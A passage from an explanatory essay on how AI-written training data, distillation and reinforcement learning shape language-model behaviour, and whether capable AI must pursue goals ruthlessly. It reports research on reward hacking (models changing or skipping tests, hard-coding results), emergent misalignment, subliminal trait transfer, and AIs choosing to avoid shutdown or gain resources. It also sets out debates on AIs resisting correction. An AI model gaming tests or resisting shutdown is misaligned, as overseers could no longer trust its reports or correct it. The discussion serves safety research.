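π(a) = (1 − λ) p_human(a) + λ p_AI(a)

The share of AI-generated text in the training data, λ, matters because post-training, low sampling temperatures and people's choices about what to publish all make AI text differ from human text. If older models copied people perfectly and users sampled from them at a temperature of 1, AI and human text would have the same distribution and λ wouldn't matter. In Gans's example, people choose the flawed output C 2% of the time and a reward maximizer always chooses it. If the maximizer wrote 10% of the data, an ideal predictor would choose C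 11.8% of the time, even though its own training involved no reward.

The formula assumes that nothing in the context shows whether a human or an AI is writing. A network that could recognize AI writing would model the two separately, as it does with other characters. It would copy AI behavior mainly in contexts that look like AI text, including a chatbot's own conversations.

### How much of the web AI writes

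The most thorough recent estimate comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that is a major source of training data. In August 2026, about 24% of pages with enough text to analyze contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then. It varied widely between kinds of page:

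| Kind of page | Share with AI text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| On the most heavily linked sites | 11.6% |
| On the least linked sites | 27.5% |

Detectors make many mistakes. Open Pangram, the main detector Visokay and colleagues used, wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text. On benchmark tests, it caught 72% of fully AI-generated English text but only 36% of AI-generated text in other languages. They corrected their estimates for both kinds of error, but think the remaining bias from overlapping misses makes the estimates too low.

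Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center got a lower figure with the same detector. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, they found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages collected in July 2026. They did not correct for AI text the detector missed, and they seem to have used a stricter threshold, since they flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. The share was 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but they note that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and that these are not a random sample.

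New articles may contain even more AI text. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that the company Graphite analyzed 65,000 web addresses and found that AI-generated articles had been about as common as human-written ones since November 2024.

These figures don't measure the share of AI text in any model's training data, because developers filter web text and add other sources. Developers also deliberately add AI text, as in Tülu 3's fine-tuning examples, and most of this added text doesn't appear in surveys of the web.

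### Models trained on their own output

When a model learns from a finite sample of another model's text, a rare action can disappear by chance. If the action has probability q and the sample contains M choices, the chance that it never appears is (1 − q)^M. For a one-in-a-million action and a million choices, this is about 37%. If the action is missing from the sample, later models trained only on text descended from that sample have no examples from which to relearn it.

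*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) brought this problem to wide attention under the name model collapse. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability. They also accumulated errors over the generations, including text that the first model would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly. They generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so already favored common text.

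Critics objected that nobody deletes the human data after training a model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained sequences of small language models on children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous data, the loss on the original kind of story rose with every generation. When the new stories were added to the old ones, the loss stayed level or fell. (The original stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so this was not a test of human text.)

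They also proved a limit for a simple linear model. If new data replace the old, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If data accumulate, generation i adds only 1/i² as much error as the first, so the total can never exceed about 1.64 times the first model's error:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

Other researchers are less reassured. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that even 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulating data only delays collapse. Part of the disagreement is about how to define model collapse. In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one image experiment, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because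 the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect average performance to hold up but models to lose some rare kinds of data, at an unknown rate. This loss matters more for moderate behavior than average performance. The guarantees for accumulated data concern average error, which rare situations hardly affect. In an image experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, models trained on accumulated data still varied the main features of faces, such as gender, but seemed to stop generating details such as glasses.

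The human-written share of the training data sets a minimum probability for each action. If people wrote at least 10% of the text for a given situation, the ideal predictor gives every action at least a tenth of the probability it has in the human text. A real network may fall below this minimum because it learns rare actions imperfectly.

### More uniform behavior is not always more moderate

If extreme actions are rare, losing rare actions sounds like an improvement. But the process removes whatever is uncommon, whether or not it is extreme. Suppose that 60% of people in some job report a safety problem and 40% keep quiet. Each new model learns only from its predecessor's choices, sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the odds every time:

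| | People | First copy | Second copy | Third copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| Keep quiet | 40% | 31% | 16% | 4% |

If 60% of people had kept quiet, silence would have risen to 96% instead. Moderate behavior is common, so greater uniformity will often favor it. But where restraint is unusual, greater uniformity makes it rarer still, for example among traders during a bubble or officials under a ruler few dare to refuse.

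Uniformity also removes disagreement, so imitators that have all converged on one response would make the same mistake. And because errors build up over generations of models, the behavior they converge on may be something people wouldn't do.

### Copying a reward-trained model

AI text changes the target of imitation most directly in distillation, where developers train one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. A common approach with reasoning models works as follows:

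1. Train the teacher with reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check.
2. Have it write out its reasoning and solutions for many problems.
3. Keep the solutions that pass the check.
4. Train the student to predict them token by token.

The student's loss is ordinary cross-entropy, so this is imitation learning, but the student is imitating behavior that the teacher learned by maximizing reward. If the teacher has learned to keep trying until the tests pass, the student learns to do so too, even if people would have stopped much earlier.

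The filter can increase the share of cheating in the training data. Suppose that in 100 attempts the teacher solves the problem honestly 50 times, fails 45 times and cheats successfully 5 times. Keeping only the solutions that pass raises the share of cheating from 5% to 9%. A student that imitated these solutions perfectly would then cheat on 9% of such problems, even though it was never rewarded for cheating.

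In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the study that found the "toxic persona" feature, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that cheated by changing or skipping tests or by hard-coding the expected results. Compared with a version trained on honest answers, the model showed some misaligned behavior beyond programming. Because the cheating examples were synthetic, the experiment shows what imitating them can do, but not how often real teacher models produce such examples.

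*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with models that had only learned to follow instructions. The distilled models gave toxic responses to harmless prompts slightly more often (20.3% compared with 17.7%) and stereotyped more often (10.5% compared with 4.9%), but they leaked private information less often under one kind of attack (49.7% of cases compared with 96.5%). None of these tests measured how hard a model pursues a goal.

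In on-policy distillation, a newer method, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. This often minimizes KL(student ‖ teacher), the order that lets the student concentrate on a few of the teacher's responses. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that, on competition mathematics, one student came to behave much like its teacher and improved its accuracy by 16.2 percentage points. Another concentrated on a narrow set of defective responses that its teacher happened to score highly. In effect, the second student treated its teacher's scores as a proxy reward and exploited their flaws.

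A student model may learn to reproduce a reward-seeking teacher's solutions without learning to seek reward. The two would behave alike on familiar tasks. On a new task with a different grader, the teacher would try to work out what that grader rewards, while a student that had learned only the old solutions would repeat them. The student is more likely to learn to seek reward if its training examples include reasoning about graders.

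### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also transfer traits that nobody can see in the examples. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described this effect, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on only the numbers from its output. The student answered "cat" more often when asked for its favorite animal.

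Their explanation depends on the teacher and the student starting from the same parameters, θ. Suppose that a small change Δ gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to changes in the parameters. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. This movement never points away from the teacher's change, because:

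Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The input can be anything, including random numbers. If the student starts from different parameters, the same change to them can have a different effect, and the argument no longer applies.

Experiments disagree on whether a shared starting model is strictly necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. After learning from a cat-loving OLMo teacher, for example, a Qwen student chose cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer even between different architectures. They counted how often a student became more likely to name the teacher's favorite animal than every control student:

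| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The numbers therefore carry a trait between different models, but usually much more weakly than between matching ones. On-policy distillation depends less on whether the models match. It passed a preference for bears between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and students that were the same model as their teacher had no consistent advantage.

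Part of the signal can be as simple as how often each number appears first in the teacher's lists. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn independently at those frequencies, which preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues found that most of the transfer depends on the few tokens where teachers with different traits would predict differently.

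The effect can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the network instead of all its parameters. In one Qwen model, training on numbers raised the rate at which it named wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%, but only to 19.9% when the test prompt called the model ChatGPT instead of Qwen. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when training all the parameters, but in a much smaller model.

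These experiments mainly concern favorite animals, so they are weak evidence that a model could pass on ruthlessness or reward-seeking in the same way. But they show that inspecting the training examples isn't enough to rule out that possibility. The risk is probably greatest when a developer uses one version of a model to train another from the same base.

### Documents about how AIs behave

AI-written text can also make a model better behaved. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how descriptions of AI in the training data affect a model's own choices. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, about 1% of the data was extra documents in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions and behaved either well or badly. Other language models wrote these documents in forms such as news articles, research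 papers and stories.

The researchers then asked each base model to act as an AI assistant and choose between two actions. The bad option offered something useful for many goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The table shows how often the models chose it, first on questions related to the extra documents and then on questions with no matching documents:

| Training data | Related questions | Other questions |
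|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Examples of AI behaving well had a much larger effect than examples of AI behaving badly, and adding good examples worked better than removing existing discussion of AI. Many of the good examples showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, and a model would not learn to do this from data that never mentioned such actions.

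Much of the benefit remained after post-training. All the models went through the same fine-tuning on about 2 million conversations, followed by training on 270,000 preference pairs. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the bad option on 9% of related questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The harm from the bad examples disappeared, and the model trained on them did better than the ordinary one, possibly because it had learned to recognize bad behavior clearly enough for later training to suppress it.

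Developers could use this method without repeating all of pretraining. Without the special prompt, the final rate was 13.2% when good examples were added throughout training and 15.2% when they were added only in the last 1%. The method lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

This is direct evidence that a character learned through prediction can outlast some later training. But the post-training did not include reinforcement learning on task success, which is the stage most likely to favor feigned good behavior. The models also chose only between two written options. The good examples did not protect them from emergent misalignment.

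### What filters can remove

A developer who wants only human text can use web archives collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This is reliable because nobody can add new text to an old archive, and earlier models had written very little of the web. But a model trained only on these archives learns nothing about later events. Filtering a current archive by publication date is harder, since most pages don't have one.

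Selecting training data by source reduces AI text but doesn't eliminate it, since even government and university sites have rates of 6%. It also changes which human behavior the training data includes. Official sites have few of the forum and personal blog posts where people explain why they settled for something good enough.

AI detectors miss much of the AI-generated text in web data. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 English pages, 328 of which contain AI text, Open Pangram would remove 236 of the AI pages and 30 of the human ones at the error rates that Visokay and colleagues measured. About 12.5% of the remaining pages would still contain AI text. In other languages, it would miss nearly two-thirds of the AI text. Proposed remedies for model collapse tend to assume that developers control the whole training loop, know which model produced the text, or have reliable labels, as *SynthSentry*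 (2026) points out, but none of these assumptions holds for someone downloading text from the web.

Removing all AI text would discard useful material, such as documents about well-behaved AIs. Removing only text with objectionable content would keep those documents, but it would not stop subliminal learning, in which a model can pick up its teacher's traits from data as innocuous as lists of numbers. Filtering web data also doesn't affect the solutions that developers deliberately collect from reward-trained models. For those, developers would have to check how the teacher behaves and what its grader rewarded.

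## Whether imitation can produce abilities beyond the human record

A model trained only on human text might be as moderate as people, but developers also want systems that can do things no person has done. If imitation can't supply such abilities, its moderation will help only until developers move on to something more capable, which Byrnes expects to happen.

### Byrnes's dilemma

Random actions would practically never build a successful company or found a new science, so an AI that does such things must have some way of finding the right actions. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that there are only two ways in practice: either the AI learned what skilled people do in similar situations, or it has goals and searches for actions that achieve them. An AI that imitates people picks up their restraint along with their skill, while one that searches favors whatever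 actions achieve its goals.

Byrnes bases a dilemma on this. Either language models stay close to human knowledge and another kind of AI overtakes them, or they go far beyond that knowledge through outcome-driven search and lose their restraint. He expects the first outcome, but thinks the resulting AI is ruthless by default in either case. He doesn't mind ruthless search in narrow tasks such as playing chess or designing chips.

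In the comments, Byrnes illustrates the limits of imitation with a sealed box. Millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years inside it, with a simulated world to explore but no new data from outside. Humanity was once in a similar position and invented language, science and industry. Byrnes thinks today's language models could not do the same. They could keep each new field of knowledge in their context, the text a model is currently working from, but he doubts that they could handle so much unfamiliar and interconnected material. They could instead update their parameters, but then they would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would build up, so he thinks the selection must depend on results. Over the centuries, this selection would replace what the models had learned from people.

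One commenter objected that good imitators of people would also invent things, because people do. Human inventors pursue results, but their social instincts restrain them, and a model might learn to imitate this restraint along with the pursuit. Byrnes replied that language models are good at imitating what a person knows before and after a month of study, but not how the person gets from one to the other. A model trained on the diaries of 1,000 people learning category theory, a branch of mathematics, would learn the theory and the usual beginners' misconceptions. He doubts that it would learn how to make sense of an entirely different subject.

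That is a claim about what networks happen to learn, since the training objective doesn't rule out learning how people learn. An ideal predictor of those diaries would have to predict how each person's understanding changes. But most text records finished work, so a model is trained on far more conclusions than examples of people working them out.

### What the bit count leaves out

The invented figures for a difficult proof in *Foom & Doom 2* can also be counted in bits, with one bit for each doubling of the chance of success:

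| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
| After next-token prediction | 0.1% | 156 |
| After training on feedback | 1% | 3 |
| After training on verifiable rewards | 30% | 5 |

Prediction supplies 156 of the 164 bits, or 95%. But this share depends heavily on where the count starts. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a program that picked tokens at random would write one particular 1,000-token proof with probability of about 2⁻¹⁷⁰⁰⁰. If the count started there, prediction's share would exceed 99.9%, even though the trained models would be the same. Many of the bits go toward writing intelligible text at all.

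The share also depends on the problem. If a predictor would find a particular proof only once in 10²⁰ attempts, raising its chance to 30% would take about 65 more bits, or about 40% of the total. Problems far beyond the human record are probably more like this one.

For moderation, the number of bits added after prediction matters more than their share of the total. If later training raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 30% by increasing the probability of every successful output by the same factor, each becomes 300 times as likely. Over ten such steps, a particular sequence of actions can become about 6 × 10²⁴ times as likely. The limit would then offer no real protection, even though prediction would still account for 95% of the bits.

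Byrnes also points out that reinforcement learning spends much of its computing power generating attempts and makes relatively few parameter updates. But the studies of weight changes found that a small update can have a large effect on behavior. Byrnes says that if reinforcement learning grows enough that his rule of thumb no longer holds, concern about deception should grow too.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

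Researchers have tested whether reinforcement learning teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems given 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised success with one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but success within 256 attempts fell.

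Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it solves given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 5% to 45%, but given 256 attempts it solves only one problem, while the base model would almost certainly solve both.

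Lucky guesses don't explain the base models' success. When Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 hard problems, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They acknowledge that sampling tokens at random would solve any problem given astronomically many attempts, so the comparison is informative only at realistic numbers of attempts.

GRPO, the usual training method, helps explain the pattern. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if every answer in a group fails, every reward equals the group's average and the model learns nothing from that problem. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of success and each group has 16 answers, every answer fails in about 98% of groups.

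If reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable, the base model should be able to produce the same results without further training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tried this by raising the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power, which favors answers that were already likely.

Sharpening the distribution over whole answers differs from lowering the temperature, which changes one token at a time. Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with a probability of 40%, and another leads to three answers with 20% each. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers gives more weight to the first opening, by 0.16 to 0.12. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the openings instead, which gives more weight to the second, by 0.36 to 0.16. Nobody can compute the sharpened distribution exactly for long texts, so Karan and Du approximated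 it by repeatedly rewriting an answer from a random point and deciding whether to keep the new version. This required about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

| Method, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Sharpened whole answers | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% |

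Sharpening nearly matched reinforcement learning in mathematics and beat it in programming, although most of the improvement came from lowering the temperature. This is encouraging for moderation because it means a model can become much more capable by favoring outputs to which it already assigns high probability, much as a chess network improves by averaging out players' errors.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a small model on harder problems, using 120 from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%, while sharpening brought no consistent improvement. They then let the base model write the answers, but wherever its first choice of token differed from the trained model's, they used the trained model's. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens but recovered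 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain on its own.

The later substitutions helped mainly because they came from the trained model. Using the base model's first choice at the points of disagreement was much less effective. Reinforcement learning had therefore taught the model to make a few decisions the base model would not have made, though the base model could write nearly everything else. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, likewise found that sharpening produced limited gains in three small models, while rewarding correct answers produced larger and more stable gains.

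In other experiments, reinforcement learning added abilities when the reward gave credit for partial progress. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained a model on a single AIME problem that it initially solved 3.9% of the time. Training with an all-or-nothing reward raised the success rate to 10.2%, while rewarding each of five steps in the solution raised it to 92.2%. However, they tested the model on the same problem they trained it on, and the step-by-step reward required knowing the solution in advance.

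In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on puzzles in a programming language they had devised, so it could not have seen any solutions. Before training, the model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts. They first rewarded it for each test case its programs passed, then only for passing all of them. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100% on puzzles of the same kind. In other experiments, trained models could combine skills they had learned separately, but struggled when a problem needed a completely different approach.

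Cai and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with a little imitation. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned a model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of its ability, then used ordinary reinforcement learning. The average share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

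Yue and colleagues' results therefore describe a common way of training and don't set a general limit. Partial credit works because it lets the model learn an improbable solution one step at a time. If a solution has five steps and the model has a 1% chance of finding each, it will get all five right about once in ten billion attempts. If it can learn each step before trying the next, it may need only about 100 attempts per step. Partial credit can just as easily lead a model to an extreme strategy that people would almost never use, so the strategy's rarity in human text would give little protection.

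### Discoveries made with an automatic check

AI systems have gone beyond the human record in mathematics by pairing a language model with a program that scores its suggestions. In FunSearch, which Google DeepMind announced in 2023, a language model writes short programs, a scorer rates them automatically, and the best go back into the prompt for the model to improve. One problem was to place as many points as possible in an eight-dimensional grid without three in a line. FunSearch found a solution with 512 points, compared with 496 in the previous best. AlphaEvolve, a similar system from 2025, found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the usual approach based on a 1969 algorithm.

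Models that started out imitating human text can help produce mathematics that no human had written, but this doesn't show that imitation alone is enough. FunSearch used a language model without further training for the task, so the model's suggestions came from what it had already learned. But it also used a scorer to select which suggestions to keep.

These systems select outputs by their results, as the second half of Byrnes's dilemma would suggest, but the selection happens outside the model. That need not make a model ruthless elsewhere, since there are few ways to get a better score from a mathematical scorer by harming anyone. But if developers train a model on such scores, habits learned from reward can spread to other tasks, as they did in Anthropic's experiments on cheating.

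On the podcast Doom Debates in early 2026, Byrnes said he thought language models could solve new olympiad problems because people have published tens of thousands of similar ones, which rely on a limited number of techniques. He guessed they would do worse than he would with a complicated programming language he had invented and never put online. He said they might arrive at an important new mathematical concept, but could not spend months building on it while keeping everything in their context.

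Storing results outside the context might get around that last limit. The commenter who discussed the sealed box with Byrnes suggested that people who could remember only the last hour might still invent things by taking careful notes. A model can likewise save its results in a file and use them later. In mathematics, a checker can keep errors from building up in those notes. In fields without one, researchers must judge ideas by slow, noisy experiments, so mistakes are more likely to remain.

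### Whether high ability requires pursuing goals

Byrnes's dilemma is a choice between imitation and outcome-driven search. Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, argues that the training method matters less than this implies. Gillen once believed that language models are safe simulators and would remain so after a little fine-tuning, but now thinks this view ignored what useful superhuman work requires.

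A system doing new research will meet obstacles that nobody has described. To overcome them, it has to understand how its actions lead to results and choose actions for their results. Reinforcement learning may be more likely than imitation to produce such a system, but if we know a system can do the research, we already know that it pursues goals in this sense. Learning that it was trained by imitation shouldn't reassure us. Gillen grants that an accurate simulation of a person would share that person's goals, but thinks developers aren't trying to build one and would have to give up a lot of capability to do so.

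This argument concerns whether a capable system pursues goals. Training could still affect which goals it pursues and what it would do to achieve them. For example, proving a hard theorem probably requires choosing intermediate results because they lead toward the proof. A system that does this is pursuing a goal in Gillen's sense, but it may have no goals beyond proving the theorem.

One reply to Gillen similarly distinguishes a system that can pursue goals well when the context calls for it from one that pursues the same goal in every context. High ability seems to require only the first, which is much less obviously dangerous. Gillen answers that the first kind of system is unstable. For example, someone who abandons their work whenever they see ice cream will get less done, notice the problem and try to fix it. Long research projects require long-term goals, which give a system a reason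 to make its other goals consistent with them. Gillen admits that it is unclear how strong this pressure is.

People are a partial counterexample, since many do excellent research without devoting their lives to one aim. Current AI agents provide some evidence too. The host of Doom Debates had expected even a simple task to push an AI toward extreme optimization, and was surprised that coding agents do long tasks well and then stop and wait for the next instruction. Byrnes replied that he expects more powerful AI to work differently, so its disposition may also differ.

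Another reply is that developers may not need superhuman ability, because many human-level systems building on each other's work could do an enormous amount of safety research. Gillen thinks the argument already applies to systems with human-level generality, and expects that if these systems' research proved mediocre, developers would make them smarter.

### How human-like safe motives need to be

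If capable systems will pursue goals, it matters how closely their motives must resemble ours to avoid disaster. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will produce AIs with alien drives, and that a superintelligent AI would create the world it most wanted, which would be worthless to people. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself, accepts that the motives may well be alien but doubts that disaster follows.

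Carlsmith thinks the argument assumes an AI with unlimited power that optimizes the world for its own values. Almost any flaw in such an AI's values could be disastrous, and a human with that much power would be dangerous too. Carlsmith instead wants developers to build AIs that follow instructions safely and help people handle later, more powerful systems. These AIs could refuse immoral orders, as long as they didn't resist correction or shutdown.

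Image classifiers show why an AI's strange motives need not lead to disaster. A classifier can label a carefully altered picture of a gorilla as a school bus, a mistake no person would make, yet classifiers work reasonably well on most new pictures. Similarly, an AI's motives could lead to odd behavior in some situations without leading it to seize power. Anyone who predicts disaster has to show that the odd behavior will appear in the situations that matter and will be catastrophic.

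On this view, a safe AI might need only a few reliable refusals, not a full set of human values. Carlsmith compares these to the restraint of an honest person, who rejects lying as an action and so won't tell a lie even to prevent five later ones. Two people can have slightly different ideas of honesty and both be safe to deal with. This offers a possible way out of Byrnes's dilemma, because an AI could search for results while ruling out certain methods, even if its other motives were not human-like.

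Search is also the main threat to this approach. An AI strongly motivated to achieve a result may look for a method its refusals don't quite cover, and a more capable AI will examine more methods. An audience member similarly said that two people whose values agree in ordinary situations may disagree sharply about the strange options an intense search finds. Carlsmith agreed that this is a reason to worry, and thinks the refusals would have to cover enough of the neighboring methods, though it isn't clear how hard that would be.

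Carlsmith also considers it plausible that pretraining gives AIs a more human-like psychology than their design suggests, but doesn't assume this would make them safe. People tend to resist being shut down or having their values rewritten, and an AI that copied human reactions might do the same. Whatever an AI's motives, Carlsmith recommends testing it thoroughly at one level of ability before giving it more power, rather than increasing its ability and power at the same time. Even if we knew a digital copy of a person's brain well, it would be unwise to give it an intelligence-enhancing drug just as it took on a dangerous job.
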